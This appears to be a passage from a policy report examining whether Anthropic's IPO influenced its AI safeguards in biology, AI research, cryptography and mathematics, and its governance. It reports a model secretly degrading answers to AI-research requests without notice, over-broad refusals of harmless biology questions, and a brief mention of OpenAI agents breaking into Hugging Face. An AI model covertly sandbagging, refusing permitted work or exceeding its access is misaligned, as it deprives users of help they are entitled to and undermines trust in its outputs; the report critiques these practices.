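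There is little sign that Anthropic kept the restriction for this purpose. It worked with the government on a way to share the capability and gave access to outsiders who might compete with it. It also described its own results publicly, which would encourage other companies to ask for the same tool. Anthropic could address remaining suspicion by publishing how many applicants it accepts, how long they wait, and whether those with competing drug programmes wait longer.

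### Blocked accounts and a stricter model

On 10 September, in the weeks before Anthropic filed publicly for its IPO, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) reported that the company had blocked scientists whose use of Claude could have supported weapons development. These cases, the five that Gounder described, show that Anthropic looked for misuse by people with scientific training, but they don't show how many such users it missed.

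If Anthropic had mainly wanted to reassure customers, it would probably not have announced that scientists might be using its product for weapons work. But the announcement may have reassured officials and investors that the company was monitoring for misuse. It also gave Anthropic a justification for keeping professional biology restricted to vetted users, although vetting may not stop a scientist who has a genuine job but intends harm.

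Two weeks later, a researcher found that Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5 refused a request that Opus 5 had answered, citing biosecurity. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (Bede, 2026) describes the test, in which Bede and the molecular biologist Joshua Quick asked several models to research a method that medical laboratories can use to remove human cells from a sample before looking for microbes. Quick gave Opus 5's answer 75 per cent. Four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, scored from 60 to 85 per cent.

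The test used one question and one judge, so it can't establish how often Opus 5.5 blocks harmless work. Bede also found the safeguards erratic. In one earlier week, an Opus model refused to explain a basic genetics term but freely discussed the genomes of dangerous viruses. Bede thought the situation had since improved, but that Opus 5.5 was a step backwards.

If free models answer a question just as well, blocking it doesn't keep the information from anyone and sends the scientist to a competitor. Comparing models this way is less useful for judging a whole category of requests, because Fable 5's safeguards existed to withhold abilities that other models lacked. A good test of the policy would compare the models on questions near the limit of what other models can do, but outsiders can't safely publish those questions.

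Opus 5.5's explanation to Bede was that it had stronger safeguards because it was more capable, and Anthropic's later test results support this. Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 without safeguards scored 82.6 per cent on a protein-design task, compared with 79.1 per cent for Mythos 5.1, the model whose biology abilities the company reserved for vetted scientists. If Anthropic had kept the old, looser Opus rules, it would have given the public an ability that met its own criteria for restriction.

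### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind did

In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), OpenAI said its models would give the general public high-level explanations but withhold detailed laboratory instructions, while vetted institutions would get much fuller help. A group of internal leaders would assess high-risk launches and advise OpenAI's executives, and a board committee would oversee the decisions. The company accepted that this could mean delaying a release or switching off features, even if users were disappointed.

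In April 2026 OpenAI applied the second half of this policy to GPT-Rosalind, its model for life scientists. According to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research*, OpenAI released the model to selected enterprise customers through a trusted access programme. Customers had to be doing legitimate research to improve human health and have strong security and internal controls. OpenAI's stated goal was to maximise use while reducing the potential for misuse.

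OpenAI had drug companies using its specialised biology model two months before Anthropic launched Fable 5 with nearly all biology blocked. This order fits a company that pursues its richest customers first, but it also fits the policy OpenAI had announced ten months earlier. The entry requirements are harder to separate from revenue, because a large drug company can prove that it has strong security more easily than a small university laboratory can. The Allen Institute, a non-profit, was among the first users, so OpenAI did not reserve the model for drug companies.

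On 1 September, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 with lower prices and fewer interruptions, including about 60 per cent fewer from its cybersecurity safeguards in a typical programming session. OpenAI said the same day that GPT-6 Astra had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity ability. It said it would release the model broadly soon, but that only trusted testers would get its strongest capabilities at first. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* described Anthropic's tone as commercially friendly and OpenAI's as more sober, and reported that Anthropic was closer to listing.

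The contrast with OpenAI does not establish that the nearer IPO made Anthropic looser. The main restrictions on Astra concerned cybersecurity, so they are not evidence of how OpenAI would have treated biology. OpenAI was also introducing a more capable model, while Anthropic was refining safeguards that it had deliberately made too broad in June. Anthropic could have loosened those safeguards considerably and still been stricter than OpenAI. OpenAI also had another reason for caution, because in July its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

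In May 2024 Google DeepMind published AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts the structures of proteins and the molecules that attach to them, without releasing the code. Outside scientists could use it only through a website, with a daily limit and a ban on commercial use. Pushmeet Kohli, who led the company's scientific work, told *Nature* that it had to balance scientists' access against the ability of Isomorphic Labs, its sister company, to pursue commercial drug discovery. Researchers protested, and the company released the code for non-commercial use that November. Google DeepMind's parent, Alphabet, had been listed for years, so a developer doesn't need a pending IPO to restrict a scientific tool for commercial reasons. Because Kohli was open about the commercial reason, the decision was also much easier to judge than one that a company explains by safety alone.

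### Three explanations for the loosening

Anthropic may have relaxed its biology safeguards because customers and investors wanted it to, because it had built a better classifier, or because the original safeguards had blocked too much. All three would reduce false positives, but their other effects would differ.

If commercial bias drove the decision, the company would likely have loosened the rules most where it stood to gain the most, and given missed cases less weight than its own criteria required. If a better classifier was the reason, false positives would likely have fallen without more missed cases, and Anthropic should have been able to show this with a test. If the change was an ordinary correction, it would likely have started with the most obviously harmless requests and followed a plan announced in advance. It might also have added a few missed cases if the original rules were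 stricter than the danger justified.

| What happened | Commercial bias | Better classifier | Ordinary correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic promised in June to narrow the block | Possible, since it was already preparing to list | Fits | Fits well |
| Everyday health questions reopened first | Fits if many small customers mattered most | Fits, as they are easier to recognise | Fits well |
| Professional biology waited for vetting | Counts against it, unless Anthropic was protecting its own drug work | Fits, as wording alone can't identify a safe user | Fits |
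| Anthropic gave no rate for missed cases in August | Fits | Leaves the main prediction untested | Leaves the size of any trade-off unknown |
| Opus 5.5 refused a question that Opus 5 answered | Counts against a simple push for sales | Counts slightly against it | Counts slightly against it |

The best explanation for the August change is an ordinary correction. Anthropic had said from the beginning that the block was broader than it wanted, and two days after the launch it repeated its promise to narrow it. It then started by unblocking questions that almost nobody considers dangerous. The promise came after the company had started preparing its IPO, so the timing can't rule out commercial influence. But a developer with no plans to list would also have wanted its best model to be able to explain a blood test.

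A better classifier probably contributed as well. Anthropic described a process of rewriting, retraining and testing, which often helps a classifier separate harmless requests from dangerous ones more accurately. Without a rate for missed cases, outsiders can't tell how much of the 85 per cent came from greater accuracy and how much from accepting more risk.

Commercial bias is the least supported explanation for August. Fear of an incident before the IPO could have made Anthropic stricter while customers' complaints made it looser, so commercial bias would explain the reopening of health questions and the stricter Opus 5.5 equally well. Supporting this explanation therefore requires other evidence, such as a pattern of exemptions that follows revenue or internal messages in which staff cite the listing. No such evidence has come to light for the biology safeguards.

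Anthropic's commercial interest is easier to see in its June decision to launch Fable 5 with nearly all biology blocked. It openly wanted to release the model quickly, and the broad block let it do so, though biologists were hurt most. The decision may still have been right, because waiting would have kept the model from everyone else without helping biologists any sooner. But it matches the earlier example of a developer that is too strict in a field from which it earns little. Anyone watching only for safeguards that Anthropic removed too early would have missed the restriction that most clearly served its interests.

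## Did restrictions in other fields follow the developers' interests?

Anthropic's customers in biology wanted its restrictions lifted, so caution mostly conflicted with sales. In AI research, the person asking for help may be building a rival product, so refusing can be both cautious and profitable. In cryptography, a government agency pressed developers to keep quiet. In mathematics, where few results are dangerous, the main decisions are when to announce a proof and who may use the model that found it.

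### Hidden limits on AI research

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, it wrote in the model's system card that Fable 5 would be less effective at "frontier LLM development", which means building the most advanced large language models, such as those behind Claude and ChatGPT. Anthropic's examples were pre-training pipelines, systems that spread training over many computers, and AI chip design. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's estimate that the limits would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations.

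When a user asked how to train a language model, Anthropic deliberately made Fable 5's answer worse without showing a notice. Its methods included changing the user's prompt, pushing the model's internal activity in a chosen direction with "steering vectors", and retraining a small part of the model. Users whose biology questions triggered a safeguard did see a notice, which said that a weaker model was answering.

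The estimate of 0.03 per cent averages over millions of people who never train a model, so the share could be much higher among those who do. If all the affected traffic came from 0.1 per cent of organisations, and each sent an average amount, Anthropic would have weakened 30 per cent of their requests. If they each sent ten times the average, it would have weakened 3 per cent.

Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's safety rationale. Anthropic argued that recent models could speed up the development of their successors, so a developer with access to Fable 5 might build powerful systems sooner. It feared that some would do so "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards", but said it was uncertain how severe the risk was. It had described the concern in a risk report in February, months before it submitted its draft IPO filing, so it didn't invent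 the argument to suit the listing.

But a company that cared only about profit would have made the same decision. In the earlier formula, a developer weighs its share of the benefit from answering, *bB*, against its share of the harm, *aH*. Helping a rival adds another cost, *L*, the business the developer expects to lose when the rival's product improves. The developer then blocks when

*p* × *aH* + *L* > (1 − *p*) × *bB*.

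If *bB* is 0.5 and *L* is 0.6, the company blocks the request even when *p*, the probability of danger, is zero. Refusing to help a competitor is therefore very weak evidence that a company believes the help would be dangerous.

The limits also cost Anthropic very little, since even 0.03 per cent of its second-quarter revenue would have been about $3.5 million. Most affected users would probably have kept paying because they couldn't tell that their answers were worse. The company's terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models, so the safeguard enforced a commercial rule as well as a safety policy. If Mowshowitz read the prospectus correctly and Anthropic's business depends on using AI to improve AI, help with AI research was one of the most valuable abilities it could keep from rivals.

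The largest rivals had strong models of their own, so smaller developers and academics probably lost the most. The Next Web (2026) reported that SemiAnalysis, a research firm that doesn't compete with Claude, found Fable 5 degrading its work on running AI models efficiently. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, complained that the limits would also hinder people using AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease.

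Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports his complaint along with several others. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the argument that AI safety was hype to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic was using its best model for frontier research while hindering anyone else who tried to do the same.

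Howard's objection is hard to answer with the reasons Anthropic gave. If Anthropic was worried about the overall pace of AI, its own research added to that pace. If it was worried about other developers' poor safeguards, a developer with good ones should have been able to qualify for full access, as vetted biologists later could, but Anthropic mentioned no such exemption in its explanation.

### Why it mattered that the limits were invisible

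A biologist who sees a fallback notice can take her question to another model, but an engineer who gets a subtly weakened design for a training system may spend a week building it. The policy was meant to reduce the danger of AI rapidly speeding up its own development, but it would have made that danger harder to measure. An academic who tests Fable 5's ability to do AI research might publish a score that is too low, and other people might then underestimate how fast that speedup could be.

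Hiding the limits also made it harder for Anthropic to learn about false positives, because users can't report a safeguard they can't see. The company could have been weakening harmless work for months without hearing about it. Anyone who got a poor answer about machine learning also had reason to suspect that Anthropic had limited the model, even if the model had just made a mistake.

Secrecy has one advantage for safety. A determined rival who can see a block knows exactly when to reword the request, whereas one who doesn't know about it may give up or build something that works badly. Anthropic also disclosed the policy in the system card before anyone caught it, which a company trying to sabotage competitors secretly would not do. However, Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* places the disclosure on page 13, and few customers read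 system cards.

Anthropic reversed the policy late on 10 June, the day after the launch. It apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and said it would send requests about frontier development to Claude Opus 4.8 and notify the user. It warned that people might see more false positives while it refined the new classifiers. Nathan Lambert, the open-model researcher who writes Interconnects, had asked why Anthropic hadn't used a visible classifier, as it did for biology. He welcomed the change but said it didn't fully restore trust.

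The Next Web pointed out that Anthropic had removed the secrecy but kept the restriction. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, would have preferred the company to drop this category of refusals. The reversal came just after Anthropic had begun the IPO process. It ended the part of the policy that angered customers and left most of the competitive benefit in place. A sincere company that had misjudged how people would react might have done the same.

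A company worried about unsafe developers would give full access to a university group or a competitor with excellent safeguards, and would refuse careless applicants even if they were too small to threaten its business. If its concern were competition, it would refuse its strongest rivals, however careful they were. Until Anthropic sets up a way to apply for full access, the breadth of its rule fits its commercial interest somewhat better than its safety argument.

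### The attacks that Anthropic published

In cryptography, Anthropic could gain by publishing its discoveries. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published on 28 July 2026, described an attack on HAWK, a digital signature system. A digital signature lets the recipient of a message check who sent it and that nobody has altered it. HAWK's designers meant it to resist quantum computers, which could solve some mathematical problems far faster than ordinary computers. The model Claude Mythos Preview found the attack in about 60 hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*.

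HAWK was only a candidate for an American standard, so the attack exposed nobody's messages, and the people choosing the new standards learned of the flaw before anyone depended on HAWK. HAWK's designers lost the most. Anthropic also published a faster attack on a version of the widely used cipher AES that had been weakened to seven rounds of scrambling instead of the usual ten. Publishing this work let Anthropic show that its model could do original research. The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison (2026) quoted the next day, thought there could be no better time for AI to become good at attacking ciphers, because the world was still deciding which new systems to trust.

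On 30 November, eleven days after its listing, Anthropic published results on lattice cryptography, which hides secrets in grids with hundreds of dimensions. The grids are easy to navigate with the secret key and very hard to navigate without it. Some systems run faster by using grids with a regular algebraic structure, but this gives an attacker a pattern to exploit. Anthropic's model had found a new way for a quantum computer to exploit that pattern.

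Outside cryptographers in the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) found the attack far too slow to threaten ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the two American standards that use structured lattices (*Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography*, 2026). Even against the smallest versions of these standards, the attack would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. CIRG was a newly formed panel of 21 experts, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected* (2026).

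The attack matters because making the components larger would add much less protection than cryptographers had believed. For a fixed number of components, the number of operations the attack needs is roughly *n* raised to a multiple of log *n*, where *n* is the size of each component. In the simplest case, with a multiple of one and logarithms to base 2, doubling *n* from 256 to 512 raises the number of operations from 2^64 to 2^81. For an attack that takes 2^*n* operations, it would rise from 2^256 to 2^512. However, ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep *n* at 256 and get stronger by adding components, and the new attack works poorly as components are added.

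CIRG expected someone to improve the attack soon but didn't know whether improvements would ever make it practical. It recommended that everyone continue moving to the new standards, choose the highest security level they could support, and design systems so that they could replace a broken cipher quickly. It also asked AI developers to report which systems had resisted their attacks and how hard they had tried to break them. Such reports would reduce the kind of selective publication that made drugs look better in trials their makers had paid for. Anthropic had already done some of this by reporting that it found no better attack on unstructured lattices and including results that strengthened the case for them.

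Anthropic had shared the results with several of the panel's members on 16 November, three days before its shares began trading. Two weeks of private review is a reasonable precaution whether or not a company is about to list, but it also meant that the news came out after the sale. *Will AI really defeat cryptography?* (Ben-Sasson, 2026) describes how the announcement left people feeling that the whole field could soon collapse, so a company about to list might well have preferred to wait. The date on which the model found the attack would help to show whether Anthropic delayed the review.

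### The weaknesses that developers withheld

On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about more serious findings. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new standards. They had reported the weaknesses to the American government, restricted access to the findings, and decided not to publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. Both were also strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks on widely used ciphers.

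In the week before the statement, on 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and helps protect American government systems, called for older encryption to be replaced faster, starting immediately. The next day the *New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked both companies some weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research. According to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), the agency wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinated closely with it.

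*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) also reported that the administration had asked for a pause, though it was unclear whether every company had agreed. According to the article, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had told officials that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. One fear was that China might steal the work. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reported that the agency disputed the reports of a requested pause and said it wasn't slowing AI. The joint statement didn't mention a pause and argued that testing models for these abilities gives defenders more time.

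The companies cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, in support. Goldwasser's *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) accepts that researchers should be careful about disclosing attacks on systems in use, especially when defenders need time to respond. But she distinguishes this from slowing the research itself. People trust a cipher because it has survived many attempts to break it, so less research gives them less reason to trust it. She also doubts that anyone can keep mathematical discoveries inside one country or a few companies.

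The joint statement supports her last point, because two companies found weaknesses independently within a few months. However, both had some of the strongest models in the world. If everyone else needed another year to catch up, a pause on further attacks could still give defenders useful time. Anthropic and OpenAI planned to move their systems to the new cryptography in the first half of 2027, and most organisations will presumably take longer. Goldwasser co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in continued investment in the field. She discloses this in her article, and her argument doesn't depend on it.

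### What publishing and withholding do for a company

A developer that publishes an impractical attack can show what its model can do without putting anyone at much risk. Other mathematicians can check the result, and the company appears capable and open. If it withholds a practical attack, it appears capable and responsible, but outsiders have to take the capability on trust. In December, the government's warning made the claim much more credible than a company's word alone would have.

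Both choices can therefore help a company's reputation, and both fit an ordinary rule of responsible disclosure. OpenAI wasn't about to go public, yet it withheld its findings on the same terms as Anthropic, whose shares were already trading. An approaching IPO is therefore not needed to explain what either company did in December.

Secrecy about the dates is harder to judge. VandeHei reported that the companies and the government had been privately discussing the problem since the summer, so Anthropic may have known about some of the weaknesses while preparing its prospectus. Investors might have seen the findings as proof of a very strong model, or as a reason for the government to intervene. The companies could fairly argue that an adversary could use exact dates to work out how quickly such discoveries are possible. But without the dates, shareholders can't tell what Anthropic knew when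 it sold them their shares.

*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies plunged that week while shares in cybersecurity companies soared. Anyone who knew what was coming, including staff who owned no shares in an AI company, could have profited by trading in either market. No evidence suggests that anyone did, but a developer that withholds such findings has to control its employees' trading as well as their access to the research.

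### How pressure from a government differs

A request from a government agency may influence a company more than the loss of a large contract, because a government can order the company to stop offering a model, while a customer who dislikes a restriction can only complain or leave. In June, for example, export controls forced Anthropic to take Fable 5 offline.

Commercial pressure usually favors releasing a capability, whereas security agencies more often want it withheld. Anthropic and OpenAI might even welcome a request to withhold that applied to both of them, because neither would fall behind the other by complying.

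The NSA also has a conflict of interest. Because it breaks foreign codes, it can benefit from a weakness nobody else knows about, which could give it a reason to discourage publication even when publication would make the public safer. Its behaviour on 2 December is evidence against this suspicion, since a secret weakness in old encryption is worth less the faster people replace that encryption. The agency could still have wanted a few months' advantage.

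Outsiders can look for commercial pressure in prices, contracts and accounts, but government pressure may be harder to see. VandeHei compared the NSA's handling of unreleased models to "a secret regulatory regime" and reported that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models. If that is right, a developer may announce a restriction as its own decision when officials required it, and outsiders could mistake compliance for caution or commercial bias. The company's internal reasons for a restriction would then be poor evidence of why it happened.

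### The Riemann hypothesis and the share sale

On 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, its mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. He had worked on it for six weeks with a version of Claude that was not publicly available, according to The News International's *Anthropic's stock market debut overshadowed by AI's claim to solve maths mystery* (2026). The volunteer communities behind Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof, verified the proof, as Mowshowitz recounts in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi, 2026).

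Caixin's opinion article *证明黎曼猜想，是一场踩中IPO节点的意外吗* (2026) asks in its title whether the proof coincided with the IPO by accident. It argues that mathematical proofs have become the most cost-effective publicity for technology companies that want to keep up a story about human-level AI, because harder real-world problems are slow and expensive to solve, with uncertain results.

The timing of the announcement can't have raised the offering price, because investors had already agreed to pay $83 a share. A company that wanted the proof to raise that price would have announced it a few days earlier. However, employees who could sell early under the lock-up terms would have gained if the proof had raised the share price after the listing.

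The announcement of the proof did not visibly raise Anthropic's share price. *Anthropic Stock Slumps Below IPO Price* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that by 24 November the shares had fallen as low as $76 before recovering to just above $79. It connects the fall with a scandal at the chipmaker Nvidia and wider doubts about spending on data centres, so the shares might have fallen further without the proof. An announcement can also fail to raise a share price even if that was its purpose.

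The delay, if there was one, could also have had an ordinary legal explanation. The law limits what a company may say during the quiet period, so Anthropic's lawyers might well have advised against announcing the most famous result in mathematics. Anthropic would then have waited to avoid lawsuits rather than to promote its shares.

The dates could also have coincided by chance. If a developer makes ten major announcements a year on random days, the chance that at least one falls within a day of its listing is about 8 per cent. But critics would have been suspicious of an announcement at any time around the sale. The chance that at least one of the ten falls between 26 October, when Anthropic filed publicly, and a week after the listing is about 60 per cent.

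Alpöge had also made an earlier announcement, whose timing had no obvious commercial purpose. In July, during the football World Cup final, he posted a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, another long-standing problem. *Frontier models, transparency and trust* (Hammersley, 2026) reports that the post had more than 39 million views by 27 July. This suggests that he announces results when he has them, though it is only one case.

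Dated files from the November project would be much better evidence. If the last part of the proof passed its computer check on 19 or 20 November, Anthropic had no finished result to hold back. If it passed on 10 November, someone chose to wait, and the company's messages might show whether lawyers, marketing staff or the need for further checks caused the delay.

Caixin's argument implies a different bias, which dates can't reveal. A company that wants publicity may use its best model and a lot of computing power on famous problems and put off obscure ones that are equally useful. It could then announce every result promptly and still give a misleading picture of what matters in mathematics. This proof is a poor example of that bias because the Riemann hypothesis was important on any view, but a long list of the problems a developer chose could reveal a pattern.

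### Who can use the best model

Hammersley is more concerned about access than timing. He argues that the best models, and the computing power to run them, are available only to a few researchers, often employees of the companies that build them. A developer's staff may settle a problem with a tool that outside mathematicians had no chance to use. When Alpöge announced his proof, Alessandro Masullo was working on a different approach to the Riemann hypothesis in a 940-page manuscript that he said was far from ready.

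This complaint applies less clearly to the July counterexample, because Alpöge said he had found it with Claude Fable 5. Anyone who paid for that model could in principle have found it too, though an employee may have had better tools and more computing power. The November proof came from a non-public model, which gave his colleagues a clearer advantage over outsiders.

OpenAI's mathematics raises the same concern. In the summer, as Hammersley was finishing his article, OpenAI announced *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. He suggested that a golden age of mathematics might be beginning, but perhaps only "for some". He was criticising a field in which private companies decide who gets the strongest tools, and therefore who makes the discoveries, and he did not question whether the results were correct. OpenAI had no IPO planned for 2026 when it was publicising its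 mathematics, so the wish to impress investors before a listing can't be the only reason for such announcements.

Developers have a real safety reason to keep a new model in-house while they test it. Mathematics can have dangerous uses too. CIRG mentions recent attacks on structured lattices that rely on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long certain problems must take to solve. But a developer that gives staff mathematicians a model for research has already judged that some people can use it safely. It could easily give a few outside mathematicians the same access under supervision.

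If safety testing explains the delay, outsiders would get access soon after the tests end, and a dangerous model would take longer than a harmless one. If competition explains it, the company would keep the model to itself longest where its staff were closest to an impressive result. Researchers could test these predictions with a log of when employees first used each model and when outsiders first could. The table lists the interest each developer would have if it cared only about its business.

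| Field and decision | Direction of interest | Direction of decision |
|---|---|---|
| AI research: hidden limits in June | Restrict, to slow rivals | Restrict |
| AI research: the reversal | Calm customers but keep slowing rivals | Reveal the limits and keep them |
| Cryptography: impractical attacks | Publish, though not just before a share sale | Publish |
| Cryptography: weaknesses in current systems | Mixed: publicity favours release, fear of panic and of the government favours silence | Withhold the methods but announce that they exist |
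| Mathematics: the Riemann proof | Publish, ideally before pricing the shares | Publish the day after trading began |
| Mathematics: the strongest models | Keep in-house while staff make discoveries | Keep in-house at first |

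## Can a company's own rules withstand the pressure?

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the Responsible Scaling Policy, have the final say on whether a model is safe enough to release. They decide whether the company has assessed the model's risks adequately and whether its plan for developing or releasing the model should go ahead (Sharma, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*).

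When Anthropic's case relies heavily on the argument that its model adds little to the danger from rivals' models, the policy requires both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve the Risk Report, which sets out the company's reasoning. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the same rule. The extra check is well placed, because a company under competitive pressure can nearly always find a less careful rival. But whoever prepares the report can avoid the check by basing the case on a different argument.

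A safety and risk committee of the board helps oversee these decisions. *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story published by KSL, lists the committee's members in late October as Chris Liddell, a former official in Trump's White House, and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis. Narasimhan knows from the drug industry how to weigh a product's harms against its benefits. However, Novartis could gain from easier access to biology models, or from an exemption that its competitors didn't get. He could stand aside when the committee discusses biology, but that would leave Liddell to do the committee's work alone.

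It is also unclear when management must bring a release to the board. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, said he didn't think he had seen an explicit rule requiring them to do so (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

### How the policy changed in 2026

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy included a promise to reduce the risks of its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. The *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, explains that the company gave this up because, if one developer paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone.

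That argument is reasonable, but it also suits a company that wants to keep releasing models, and Anthropic adopted it about three months before submitting its draft IPO filing. The later changes in Anthropic's revision log were more mixed.

| Date in 2026 | Change | Effect on management's freedom |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic dropped the promise to act regardless of rivals, and began to publish Risk Reports and safety goals | More freedom to proceed, but more to disclose |
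| 2 April | Anthropic stated more clearly that it may pause even when the policy doesn't require it | None in substance |
| 29 April | The trust gained the right to request outside reviews of Risk Reports, approve the reviewers and receive regular briefings | Less |
| 26 May | Anthropic revised the threshold for models that could help create new chemical or biological weapons | Depends on the wording |

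The May revision came two weeks before Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and judged that the underlying model fell short of this threshold. Anthropic said the new wording tracked the threat better. Under the July version, a model meets the threshold if a well-resourced team could use it in place of one of the world's few leading specialists to design and deploy a weapon from start to finish. A company that hoped to stay below the threshold would want a demanding test like this one.

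But Anthropic published a marked-up copy of the revision, so anyone can compare the old and new wording. Meeting the threshold would mainly have required the company to extend its safeguards to more kinds of request, and it did that anyway in June by blocking nearly all biology requests. The revision therefore made little difference to Fable 5's public release.

### Whether the rules reach a classifier

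Most of the policy concerns whole models, but it sets a minimum standard for the classifiers that guard against chemical and biological weapons. They must be at least as robust as Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, which were trained on written rules. Anthropic cautions that "Specifics may change" but promises protection at least as strong over time.

Fable 5's original biology block covered far more than weapons, so Anthropic could remove most of it in August and still meet the minimum, provided the new classifier was as good at stopping questions about weapons. The approvals Sharma describes apply to Risk Reports, so a change to one classifier would probably need approval from the board or the trust only if it altered a report's conclusions. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the prospectus denies the trust any authority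 over day-to-day management or strategy. Trustees don't approve individual refusals or adjustments to a filter.

The policy's standards for these classifiers also set a minimum level of protection but no maximum. A company could block a whole science because it earned little there, or refuse to help AI researchers because they might become rivals, and still comply. The board's safety committee could fill much of this gap by reviewing both wrongly blocked requests and missed cases in each restricted field every quarter.

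### The trust and the founders

The trust's main power is over the board. Its single Class T share has no economic value but generally lets it elect and remove four of the seven directors. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) lists the other trustees as Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; and Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve.

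That left one of the trust's five seats empty. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge, had given it up in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Nothing suggests that the prospect of a job affected his work as a trustee. But a trustee who hopes to join the company has a conflict of interest even if he owns no shares, and requiring trustees to wait a few years before joining would reduce it.

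The trust can lose its majority on the board if one of its seats is empty. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, lists the directors as of 7 October, before the IPO. The trust had chosen three, shareholders had chosen three, and the trust's fourth seat was vacant. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break ties, so he would have decided if the two groups had disagreed.

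Anthropic's seven founders control the other three seats through a single, jointly owned Class F share. According to Anthropic's prospectus, the share carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the directors the trust doesn't choose. Amodei owned only about 2 per cent of the company, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*, so the founders' control depends on this share.

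The share protects the founders from investors who might vote them out for delaying a model, but it doesn't remove their own interest in the share price. A 2 per cent stake in a $1 trillion company is worth $20 billion, so a 5 per cent fall in the share price would cost Amodei $1 billion on paper. The founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, but like staff who plan to donate, they still have reason to want a high price.

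Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees have their own Class E shares, which carry votes only on limited matters. He also thinks the trust looks well suited to governing a company but not designed for AI safety.

Outside shareholders would find it very hard to enforce the trust agreement. Sharma explains that an investor or group must hold at least 10 per cent of the relevant votes for a year before suing, and keep at least that percentage throughout the case. The founders' special share and any shares owned by trustees don't count towards the total. If the shares that do count were worth $700 billion, the investors would need to hold $70 billion worth. Nobody who first bought shares at the IPO could qualify before November 2027.

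Some of Anthropic's business partners are rich enough to hold that much, but the partners mainly own Class N shares, which usually have no vote. The trustees, the company and the founders' joint holding can also enforce the agreement, but in many disputes at least one of them would be accused of breaking it.

### What public benefit status requires

Delaware law governs Anthropic and requires its directors to balance shareholders' returns against other interests, but gives them wide discretion. A director meets this duty if the decision is informed and disinterested, and if some person of sound judgment would approve it. Owning shares does not by itself create a conflict of interest in this balancing, unless it would in an ordinary company.

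Only shareholders can sue over the balance. In a listed company, they need 2 per cent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offering price, $2 million bought about 24,000 shares, so many investment funds could bring such a case, though almost none could enforce the trust agreement. A patient whose treatment was delayed by a biology restriction could not sue under this rule, and the victim of an attack would have to bring some other claim for damages.

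Public benefit corporation status is more useful for defending a costly decision than for forcing a company to make one. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Elon Musk's offer for Twitter. He says the directors' duty to shareholders would have required them to accept such a high price even if they had thought Musk was the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered other interests as well. Anthropic's directors could similarly defend a biology restriction against shareholders who wanted the lost revenue. They could also defend lifting the restriction by pointing to the patients that would help.

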